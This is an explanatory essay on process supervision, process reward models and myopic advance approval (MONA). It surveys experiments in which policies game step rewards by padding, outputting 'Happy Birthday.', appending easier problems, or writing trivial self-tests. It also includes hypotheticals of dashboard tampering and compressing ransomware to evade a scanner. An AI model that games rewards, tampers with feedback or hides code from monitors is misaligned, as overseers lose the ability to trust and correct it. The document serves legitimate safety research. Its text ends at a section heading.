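# Objections to process supervision as a route to safe, capable AI

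## What process supervision is and what its safety claim assumes

Process supervision trains AI systems, mostly language models, by rewarding or penalizing each step of their work. People, or a model that imitates their judgments, evaluate the steps. The alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Researchers at DeepMind and at Ought, a lab that was building an AI research assistant, described the contrast in 2022, and OpenAI published a larger study of it a year later. All of them hoped process supervision would improve safety as well as accuracy. The argument is that a model rewarded for reasoning in ways people approve of has little to gain from reaching a good-looking result by bad means.

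Critics have objected to that argument on several grounds. They have not always had the same proposal in mind, because at least three are called process supervision.

### One solution, scored two ways

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on grade-school word problems and printed one solution that shows the difference between the two kinds of feedback. In the problem, a man changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. It first worked out, correctly, that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then reached the correct final answer, 12, by writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are "2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12.

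Under outcome supervision, a program compares 12 with the answer key and gives the solution full reward despite its nonsensical steps. Under process supervision, a person looks for the first major mistake, which Uesato and colleagues defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. The person labels every step before the mistake "correct" and every step from the mistake onward "incorrect". The mask solution would therefore earn credit only for its opening step, and even the line with the right answer would count as incorrect because it comes after the mistake.

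Now suppose the model had reasoned well but slipped at the end, multiplying 6 by 2 to get 14. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution no credit and doesn't show where the error is. Process supervision credits the good step and marks the multiplication as wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues believe this extra precision explains why step labels worked better than answer labels in their OpenAI study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

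Models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, Uesato and colleagues found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from their most outcome-based model, against 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models had similar final-answer error rates (23.5% and 22.3%), so checking answers alone would have revealed little difference between them. The step figures are noisy, though. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

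### The parts of the training setup

The policy is the model being trained. Given a problem and the steps so far, it produces the next step, and the text it writes on the way to an answer is its chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes attempts, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a trained model or a program. A reward is verifiable when a program computes it exactly, as with an answer key.

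People cannot read every step that a policy writes over a long training run. Developers instead collect a batch of human labels and train a process reward model, or PRM, to predict them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives compact definitions. An outcome reward model takes a question $q$ and a complete solution $x$ and returns

$$p = \text{ORM}(q, x),$$

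the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. A PRM returns a number for each step $x_t$, given the question and the steps before it:

$$p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t).$$

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities together and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gave the first step of the mask solution 0.98 and the second 0.05, the solution's score could not exceed 0.049. A good outcome reward model should score the same solution close to 1.

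Developers can use these scores to select among a model's solutions or to train the model. Lightman and colleagues used them for selection. A fixed model, never trained on the PRM's scores, wrote many solutions to each problem, and they submitted the one the PRM scored highest. This method solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a benchmark much harder than grade-school arithmetic. In one of their setups, Uesato and colleagues also used the scores for training. At each step, the model proposed 96 candidate continuations, and they added the one the PRM scored highest to the solution, stopping when it reached an answer or 15 steps. They then trained the model on the finished solutions and began another round.

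The difference matters because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it hard. A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Selection puts some of this pressure on a grader, since the best-scoring sample out of a thousand may have come first because of a grading mistake. Training adds much more pressure, because the policy can learn where the grader's mistakes are and keep exploiting them. PRMs are also vulnerable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a PRM as a learned verifier that reintroduces at the step level the gameability that verifiable rewards had removed at the answer level.

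### Three proposals under one name

Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. use process supervision to mean labeling the steps in a model's chain of thought. Each step is a line of text, and a grader marks whether it is correct. This design does not constrain what happens inside the network between lines. Uesato et al. note that the written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations, and they urge particular caution wherever a model might deceive. Later researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how far written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A related term, "monitorability", refers to how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behavior by reading its chain of thought.

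Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, April 2022) is about the design of whole systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun want developers to build AI from subtasks that people understand, and to supervise each subtask directly. Their running example is a review of the evidence on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. One part of the system clarifies the question, and another searches for papers. Other parts check whether each study addresses the question, is a randomized trial and has a tolerable risk of bias. A last part combines the studies that pass. If none pass, the system relaxes the question and searches again. A person can demonstrate or judge each of these subtasks in a short time, and no part learns from whether the final advice turned out well.

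That last restriction matters most, because dividing a system into named parts achieves little if a single final score trains them all. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a part that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all of MuZero's parts together to maximize expected reward, so, as Ought notes, the part that looks like a world model need not contain anything a person could interpret.

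In the remaining proposal, advance approval, a judge rates each proposed action before anyone carries it out. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes training tasks of the form "Produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans" instead of "accomplish X". Karnofsky took the idea mainly from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier described agents that choose whichever action an overseer would rate highest after long consideration.

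*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023), written by a skeptic, gives the fullest account of the mechanics. The AI thinks for a while in a sealed environment, with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, then proposes a step, such as sending a certain email. For a small fraction of proposals, people pause the AI and judge how reasonable the step looks, without taking it. They use that judgment to update the model, but only on what it did since the previous step, so the reward never depends on what happened in the world. (This scheme is now also called MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) The thinking can be opaque. Five hours of brainstorming that nobody reads, followed by one proposed email, still counts as process supervision in Karnofsky's sense, but it would defeat the purpose of Ought's version, which depends on keeping hidden computation small.

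Byrnes at first found the word "process" close to a trick, since each printed step is itself the outcome of a hidden computation. Ought partly concedes the point, placing systems on a spectrum and granting that neural networks are always partly outcome-based. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but the proposals differ in how much happens unseen between two judged points. The unseen part can be one line of arithmetic, one subtask or an afternoon of planning.

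### The safety case

The safety case for process supervision begins with outcome supervision's reliance on proxies. Developers reward proxies because nobody knows how to write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", and a proxy cannot fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. Ought argues that as systems grow more capable, more and more effort goes into scoring well on those proxies. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to score well, some system will eventually do it. A system built from parts whose roles people understand, each made for its own role, would not be organized around a final score. Ought calls this "safety by construction", but claims only that such a system "may be able to avoid this failure mode" and that progress in this direction helps "on the margin" even if some outcome-based training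 remains.

OpenAI's version of process supervision applies to a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the method directly trains the model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process that happens to reach a good result. Lightman and colleagues go further and call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards the approved reasoning directly instead of using results as a proxy.

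Uesato and colleagues also argue that process supervision avoids rewarding tampering, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction over time could earn more reward by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, the assistant might still shift their preferences, but the shift would not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not select for it. This advantage doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation.

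Safer methods often carry an alignment tax, a loss of ability, speed or money in exchange for safety. OpenAI reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, because the grader trained on steps picked out correct solutions more often than the one trained on final answers. It added that nobody knew how far this result would apply to other fields.

The safety claim rests more on argument than on evidence. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so "inherently safer" describes a training run they did not carry out. Uesato and colleagues did train policies on step scores, but in a domain where rewarding results and rewarding reasoning have nearly the same effect, because a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer. Their outcome reward models, trained only on final-answer labels, agreed with human step labels 85% of the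 time and with their own answer-based labels only 77% of the time. A policy trained against one of these models made faulty steps in 3.4% of the solutions where its final answer was correct, compared with 3.8% for a similar policy trained against a true process reward model, a difference well within the noise. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of supervision to diverge in fields where bad behavior raises the score, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. The safety claim is about those fields, and neither group ran an experiment in one.

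### What has to be true

For process supervision to deliver safe and useful AI, seven things need to hold.

1. Step rewards must resist gaming, so that a policy trained hard on them learns to reason better and not merely to write steps that score better.
2. Judging an action before anyone carries it out must remove the dangerous kinds of gaming, such as tampering with the feedback or seizing resources unnoticed.
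3. Graders must catch the errors in the steps they read, including errors that a capable model has made hard to see.
4. Steps that are each acceptable must add up to a sound conclusion or a safe plan.
5. The written reasoning must drive the answer, and it must stay honest after training starts to reward it for looking good.
6. Approval must shape the model's goals as well as its visible conduct, which goal misgeneralization would prevent: the model would learn a goal that fits the training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations.
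7. The resulting systems must be capable enough, at a tolerable price, that developers choose to build them this way.

The proposals do not depend equally on these assumptions. Step labels are the most vulnerable to gaming and missed errors because the usual grader is a process reward model (PRM), which a policy can learn to exploit through the rewards it receives. *VeriGate* (2026) treats such exploitation as a reason not to use PRM scores as the main reward. Step labels are also the most vulnerable if the chain of thought does not produce the answer, because they then grade an account of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

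Advance approval does not depend on faithful text, because the judge rates the proposal, not the thinking behind it. Its central promise is to meet the second condition. It is weaker on goals, because the model could develop unintended ones during hours of planning that nobody reads, and on capability, because the model gains nothing from a good idea that its judge cannot recognize as good.

Ought's subtask systems depend above all on someone being able to divide a long task into short pieces that make sense separately and recombine into the right answer. They are also the most vulnerable to competition. Ought itself expected strong pressure to retrain the parts of most systems together for whatever overall metric their owners care about, after which the parts would no longer have the meaning their designers intended.

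## How models learn to game rewards for individual steps

A step score, like a matching final answer, is a proxy for sound reasoning, so Goodhart's law applies to both. A model can earn reward for steps that only look good. Critics therefore argue that process supervision changes what a model games but doesn't remove the incentive to game.

Advocates of process supervision need only show that step scores are harder to exploit than scores for final results, or at least that they fail in less harmful ways. The experiments on this are recent and nearly all in mathematics, and their findings depend heavily on what else the reward includes.

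### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies that training might reach. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the true reward function, the one that captures what the developers want, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total it can expect under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

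$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Switching from one policy to the other can then raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true one.

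One example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom happens to be safe, even though it ignores the kitchen, because a set of rooms that scores higher under this reward is never worth less to the owner.

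Safe simplifications like that are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if training can adjust the probability of every action a little in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does (or when one of the two rewards is constant). Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't change this. Imperfect but safe proxies do exist for any finite list of policies, given a small missing condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training shifts those probabilities continuously, which is much closer to the case where safe proxies don't exist.

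So a PRM is unlikely to be unhackable. The theorem applies equally to outcome supervision, since a final-answer check is also a proxy for sound reasoning.

This definition is very strict, since one misordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training run would encounter it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than some reference policy, such as the model before training. PRMs almost certainly fail the strict test, but experiments are needed to determine whether they fail the looser one.

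### Each way of combining step scores has its own exploit

Reinforcement learning has to turn a solution's step scores into a reward, and the rule it uses determines which exploit works. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume a PRM that gives 0.9 to sound steps, 0.1 to faulty steps, and 0.98 to remarks too trivial to be wrong, such as "Let us read the problem carefully".

| Rule | Sound solution (5 sound steps) | Wrong solution (3 sound steps, 2 faulty) | Same wrong solution plus 25 trivial steps | One trivial remark, no solution | What raises the reward |
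|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 2.9 | 27.4 | 0.98 | Writing more steps |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 | Padding |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | Saying nothing of substance |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.98 | Writing as few steps as possible |

If the step scores are averaged, a wrong solution with enough padding scores higher than a sound one. A single trivial remark also scores higher than the sound solution under every rule except the sum, because nothing in the remark can be wrong.

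The standard approach in reinforcement learning is to credit each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, usually discounted by distance. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one solution they analyze, three planning steps come before six working steps, some of them wrong. The PRM gave the wrong steps negative scores, so summation made the planning more likely and the attempts at working less likely. The policy learned to plan without ever solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged around 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training, which looks like hacking even by the forgiving standard.

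Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and since revised, tried a reward that includes an average. Their PRM is a language model that judges each step in turn and then gives an overall verdict on the solution. If it marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct and its verdict is $y$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), a properly formatted solution earns

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y.$$

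A failed solution ($y = 0$) with three correct steps out of five earns a reward of 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the policy adds 15 trivially true steps, 18 of 20 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36, even though the solution still fails.

The larger weight on the verdict does not prevent this. A solution with a correct verdict always earns at least 0.6 and any other solution at most 0.4, but a policy's expected reward is an average over many problems. Suppose one policy solves 50% of them with every step correct and earns 0.24 on the rest, for an average of 0.62. Another policy solves only 45%, also with every step correct, but pads its failures to earn 0.36 on the rest, for an average of about 0.65. The second policy is worse but earns more, so the two are a misordered pair as defined above.

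Padding works especially well on hard problems because the training algorithm scores solutions relative to one another. Rahman and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in their case, and measures how many standard deviations each reward lies from the group's average. If all 16 solutions fail, each gets a verdict of 0 and only the step average varies. Suppose half are padded and earn 0.36, while the other half earn 0.24. The average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the padded solutions lie one standard deviation above the average and the others one below. Right and wrong answers lie the same distances from the average when a group is evenly split between them under a plain 0-or-1 reward. On such a problem, the algorithm therefore reinforces padding as strongly as it would otherwise reinforce correct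 answers.

In the training runs, the number of steps rose along with the reward, and this formula produced the lowest accuracy of the four reward designs compared. The policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The longer solution uses a whole step to note that 97 "is another number in base b". Both solutions reach the right answer, but the longer one lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it. Padding makes the penalty for such a mistake very small, since one bad step in 39 lowers the reward by about 0.01.

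Correcting for length can produce the opposite behavior. In another ScalePRM design, each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. The policy learned to pack its whole solution into one step, which earned the full +1. Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline that turned out to penalize solutions with more steps. Their policy also ended up writing a single enormous step, so the PRM again had no separate steps to judge.

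Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the incentive to pad, because extra steps can't raise the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues trained with this method and it delayed reward hacking considerably, but hacking still appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone. In the run they plot, it began at training step 270, when the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to submit nothing. Their PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so it can't penalize a step for being the last one. They consider the problem inevitable with PRMs of this type.

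Developers could also leave the step scores out of the reward and use only the PRM's score for the whole response. When Rahman and colleagues did this without restrictions on format, the policy learned to append a second, easier problem to its response. One question asked how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, a walking speed, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave the whole response a perfect score. Average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

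### Graders that pass inspection can still fail in training

Testing a PRM thoroughly before training against it is a natural defense, but it can fail. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues used set a new record on ProcessBench, a benchmark on finding the first error in a solution, yet it later gave high scores to "Happy Birthday." It had also raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6% when used to pick the best of 1,024 answers from a fixed model.

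Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied this gap directly in *Reward Under Attack*. They first measured how altering solutions changed the scores given by two PRMs, each with seven billion parameters. Skywork's PRM estimates whether a solution is on track to succeed, and its score for the last step is used as the solution's score. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, and its lowest step score is used. Harmless edits, such as rewording a solution or making it longer or shorter, changed both models' scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases.

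The PRMs penalized some damaging edits much more than others. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the score from Qwen's PRM fell by 0.78 on average, but the score from Skywork's fell by only 0.15. Changing the numbers in the question while leaving the solution alone lowered the scores by 0.85 and 0.45. But when the question was deleted, Qwen's PRM scored solutions almost as highly as before, with a drop of just 0.07, and Skywork's scores fell by 0.20.

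The paper's results for swapping in an unrelated question are hard to interpret because its text and table disagree. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably detected the swap, with a typical score drop of 0.8, while Qwen's largely failed to detect it. The table of averages shows the reverse, with a drop of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen. On either account, at least one of the PRMs often failed to detect that a solution belonged to a different problem. A search for token strings that inflate the scores of flawed solutions worked on some PRMs and failed on others.

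They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. With a smaller version of Skywork's PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had collapsed to producing one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that only penalizes errors would not lower its score.

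Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned from Skywork's PRM by rewording its solutions to a new set of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The PRM's scores had averaged 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style.

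The remaining 57% persisted after rewording, but accuracy had hardly changed, so it is hard to call this better reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues describe what this PRM encourages as elaborate but flawed.

The 43% is surprising because rewording changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average in the earlier tests. Those tests used the larger version of the PRM, which may explain part of the difference. The more likely explanation is that ordinary solutions seldom contain the phrasing that inflates a score, while training reinforces it. If so, a developer who tested this PRM only on ordinary solutions would have concluded that style didn't affect its scores.

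These runs are close to a worst case. A model this small can solve almost no AIME problems, so gaming was nearly the only way it could increase its reward. The study covers one small policy, two PRMs and one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence about how a stronger policy would behave on problems it can solve. The larger policies in the other two studies improved at mathematics under some of the reward designs.

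### How well the repairs work

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models for selecting solutions. They found the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, partly because of severe reward hacking. DeepSeek, for example, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 reasoning model. More recent work shows that careful design can avoid much of the damage.

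Rahman and colleagues stopped the appended problems with simple format checks, which required a solution to contain exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. With these checks, training on their best PRM's verdicts raised the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training with verifiable rewards. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the PRM-trained policy still leads when each model gets 16 attempts per problem, scoring higher on all six by about 3.7 points on average.

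This is good evidence that a policy can train against a PRM for a full run and outperform one trained on exact answers. It is weaker evidence for rewarding steps, because the reward behind the 47.4% was the PRM's overall verdict and included no step scores. The steps mattered only because the PRM wrote out a check of each one before reaching its verdict. A version that marked the steps without written checks averaged 44.1%, about the same as verifiable rewards.

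Designs that used the step marks directly ranged from the worst result to the best. The best design did not punish steps marked correct in failed solutions or reward steps marked wrong in successful ones. It reached 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, it also produced longer and longer solutions, in which the PRM marked few steps as wrong. The PRM was also twice the size of the policy, an advantage that a developer won't have when training its largest model.

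Cheng and colleagues changed how credit reaches each step. They multiplied every step's reward $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest-scoring step:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i.$$

When the constant $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so the sum of the new rewards is close to the minimum of the old ones. A standard training algorithm can then keep adding up rewards. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps receive almost no credit.

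With this change, training with the PRM alone brought the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model to an average of 49.3%, against 48.3% for verifiable rewards, and took about 30% as many training steps to match their accuracy. These figures come from the best version of the model saved during each run, so they don't reflect what happened after step 270. Stopping early is a legitimate defense, since Skalse and colleagues named limiting optimization as one of two ways to prevent hacking in practice, along with limiting the set of possible policies. But choosing the best saved version requires a way to measure true performance.

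Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems made training more stable and raised the average further, to 53.3%. Most of that further gain came from one contest set, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by 3.3 points or less, and two of them fell. Two other base models gained 2 and 3 points from the mixture of rewards, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

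The mixture didn't always prevent collapse. Summation collapsed at step 25 with or without it. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in a run on a general-purpose model, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started writing long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed over the next five updates. Giving such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

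### Tasks with exact answers and tasks with judged results

Researchers could recognize the gaming in these experiments because they knew the right answers. Cheng and colleagues recorded accuracy during their PRM-only runs without using it for training, which let them see what went wrong at step 270. Judged by the PRM's reward alone, the run appeared to be going better than ever, as did the run in which the reward climbed above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. A person reading samples would have noticed "Thank you." at once, but elaborate and wrong mathematics takes much longer to catch.

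When the correct answers are known, developers can also limit the damage that a process score can do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. If the output is in the right format, the model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and $1 + \lambda p$ for a right one, where $p$ is 1 if the explanation passes a quality check and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The model therefore can't increase its reward for a wrong choice by improving the explanation.

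The reward is still hackable in the strict sense, because a policy could give up some right choices in exchange for explanations that score better. But the number it could give up is limited, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, full marks for every explanation could make up for losing at most one right choice in eleven. The ScalePRM formula has no such limit, because it rewards failed solutions for their steps.

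In tasks like this, process supervision can reduce the incentive to game the reward. A policy has to satisfy both the answer check, which blocks wrong answers with good-looking reasoning, and the process score, which discourages right answers with bad reasoning. The process score is less necessary in mathematics than in most fields. Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested very rarely solved MATH problems through invalid reasoning, because a problem with so many possible answers is hard to guess correctly.

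By contrast, a model that picks the better of two responses can be right half the time by guessing. Among correct picks, the explanation was flawed in 26% of cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller open model. These percentages are estimates, based on a comparison with explanations that people had written. Even so, the difference from mathematics is large, which suggests that process supervision would help most where the result is a matter of judgment.

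Those are also the tasks in which graders are easiest to game. For their quality check, Wang and colleagues compared the model's explanation of each pair with a person's. In a test on 49 examples, the most accurate method was right 94% of the time. It measured recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. They decided against it because it tends to cause reward hacking. Adding points never lowers recall, so a policy can only gain by listing every complaint it can come up with. They chose a method that uses fewer resources and also counts irrelevant points against the model, although it was right only 86% of the time. They also trained a second model to predict these scores for examples without a human explanation, and had to keep updating it because the policy's explanations drifted away from those the second model was trained on.

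Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is no substitute for checking its answers against a key. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own 16 attempts. This worked about as well as verifiable rewards for 150 training steps, but then the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

When people compare two responses, there is at least a record of which one they preferred. A research plan or a legal strategy may have no such record before someone acts on it. In that case, graders produce both the step scores and the final verdict, and requiring a policy to satisfy both helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs that have complementary weaknesses, but they didn't train a policy against such a combination.

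For tasks of this kind, the critics are mostly right that under process supervision, a policy that would have learned to game results learns to game steps instead. That could still make systems safer if gaming steps does less harm. A policy that earns full marks for an empty sentence wastes a training run, whereas one that earns them by corrupting a sensor may hurt people. But this defense holds only if the policy gets no reward from the effects of its actions, and experiments on written mathematics can't test that.

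## What judging actions before they are carried out prevents, and what it does not

Advance approval rewards a policy for actions that a judge approves before they are carried out, so the policy gains nothing from the actions' actual effects. The policy can still game the judge. Karnofsky favors the method because he thinks an AI that oversells its proposals is tolerable, whereas one that learns to benefit from unnoticed tampering could lead to people losing control of AI systems.

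### Why a harmful action earns nothing from its success

Byrnes's reconstruction of the proposal starts with a gradual failure. An AI does something slightly improper that helps with its task, such as acquiring a little money or influence it shouldn't have, and nobody notices. The result scores well, so training reinforces the behavior. The AI then does it more often, more skillfully and less visibly, and training reinforces that too, until the AI can escape human control.

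Advance approval breaks this cycle because the judge scores a proposal before anyone acts on it, and the training update applies only to the reasoning behind that step. A person or a simple script carries out the proposals that nobody audits, so the AI can still get things done, but it is never trained on the results.

Suppose an AI that manages online sales proposes an email asking for editing rights to the sales dashboard. With those rights it could later inflate the figures. Under outcome supervision, the inflated figures raise the reward two weeks later, and training partly reinforces sending the email. Under advance approval, the judge scores the email before anyone sends it, and the later figures don't affect that score. The judge may suspect nothing and give the request a decent score. But an equally sensible email asking for a weekly report would score just as well, so training doesn't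 favor the one that makes tampering possible.

A judge who scores proposals in advance doesn't have to recognize the danger in a plan, as long as the dangerous part doesn't look like an advantage. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is trained to make money and discovers ransomware, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, because the agent still makes money. The judge would see no benefit in compression, even without having thought about scanners.

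This argument depends on the AI thinking in a sealed environment. Each training update covers everything the AI did since its previous step, so if it could reach the internet while thinking, training might reinforce improper conduct that led to a better proposal. Byrnes thought in 2023 that ordinary security work could keep such a habit from developing by accident. Containing an AI that is already trying to get out is much harder, and approving its actions in advance doesn't solve that problem.

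### The change to the training objective

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training algorithm. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, a policy gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, it gets a high total reward by following an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Getting editing rights and later inflating the sales figures is a multi-step hack.

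Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$ and $r(s_i, a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ there. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Through the sum, an early action gets credit for later success. MONA removes the sum and puts a forecast in its place, so that the policy maximizes

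$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, a judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A policy can still learn actions that help only much later, provided the judge can see in advance why they would help.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a policy choosing an action under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas under MONA the incentive covers only the immediate state and the two rewards for that action. One of those rewards is the approval, so the incentive to influence the judge remains.

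Scoring individual steps doesn't by itself stop an algorithm from favoring strategies whose faults nobody detects. If later rewards still count toward earlier steps, the algorithm favors a process that both looks good and leads to a high-scoring result, which can include such strategies. To isolate this effect, Farquhar and colleagues ran language-model experiments comparing two methods that used the same step rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

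### A worked example: a model that writes its own tests

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, receives a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes the program, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. This resembles work in which people can check only part of the result and rely on the AI to help define success.

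The reward for the tests has a tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the program passes seven of ten varied tests, but would pass all ten if they were copies of one easy test. These pass rates are invented, and the table leaves out discounting and some small terms for length and format.

| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
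|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of one easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favors the easy tests because they make the next step more rewarding. MONA gives both sets the same credit.

One problem was to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA policy called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary policy settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

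Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on tests that Farquhar and colleagues held back. Both policies tried the trick during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from never encountering it.

The setup was somewhat artificial. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have solved these problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored and learned. MONA also leaves a weaker incentive to write simple tests, which are easier to get right and so slightly favored by the score for correctness alone. This didn't produce trivial tests in the MONA runs.

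### A concealed nationality and a blocked camera

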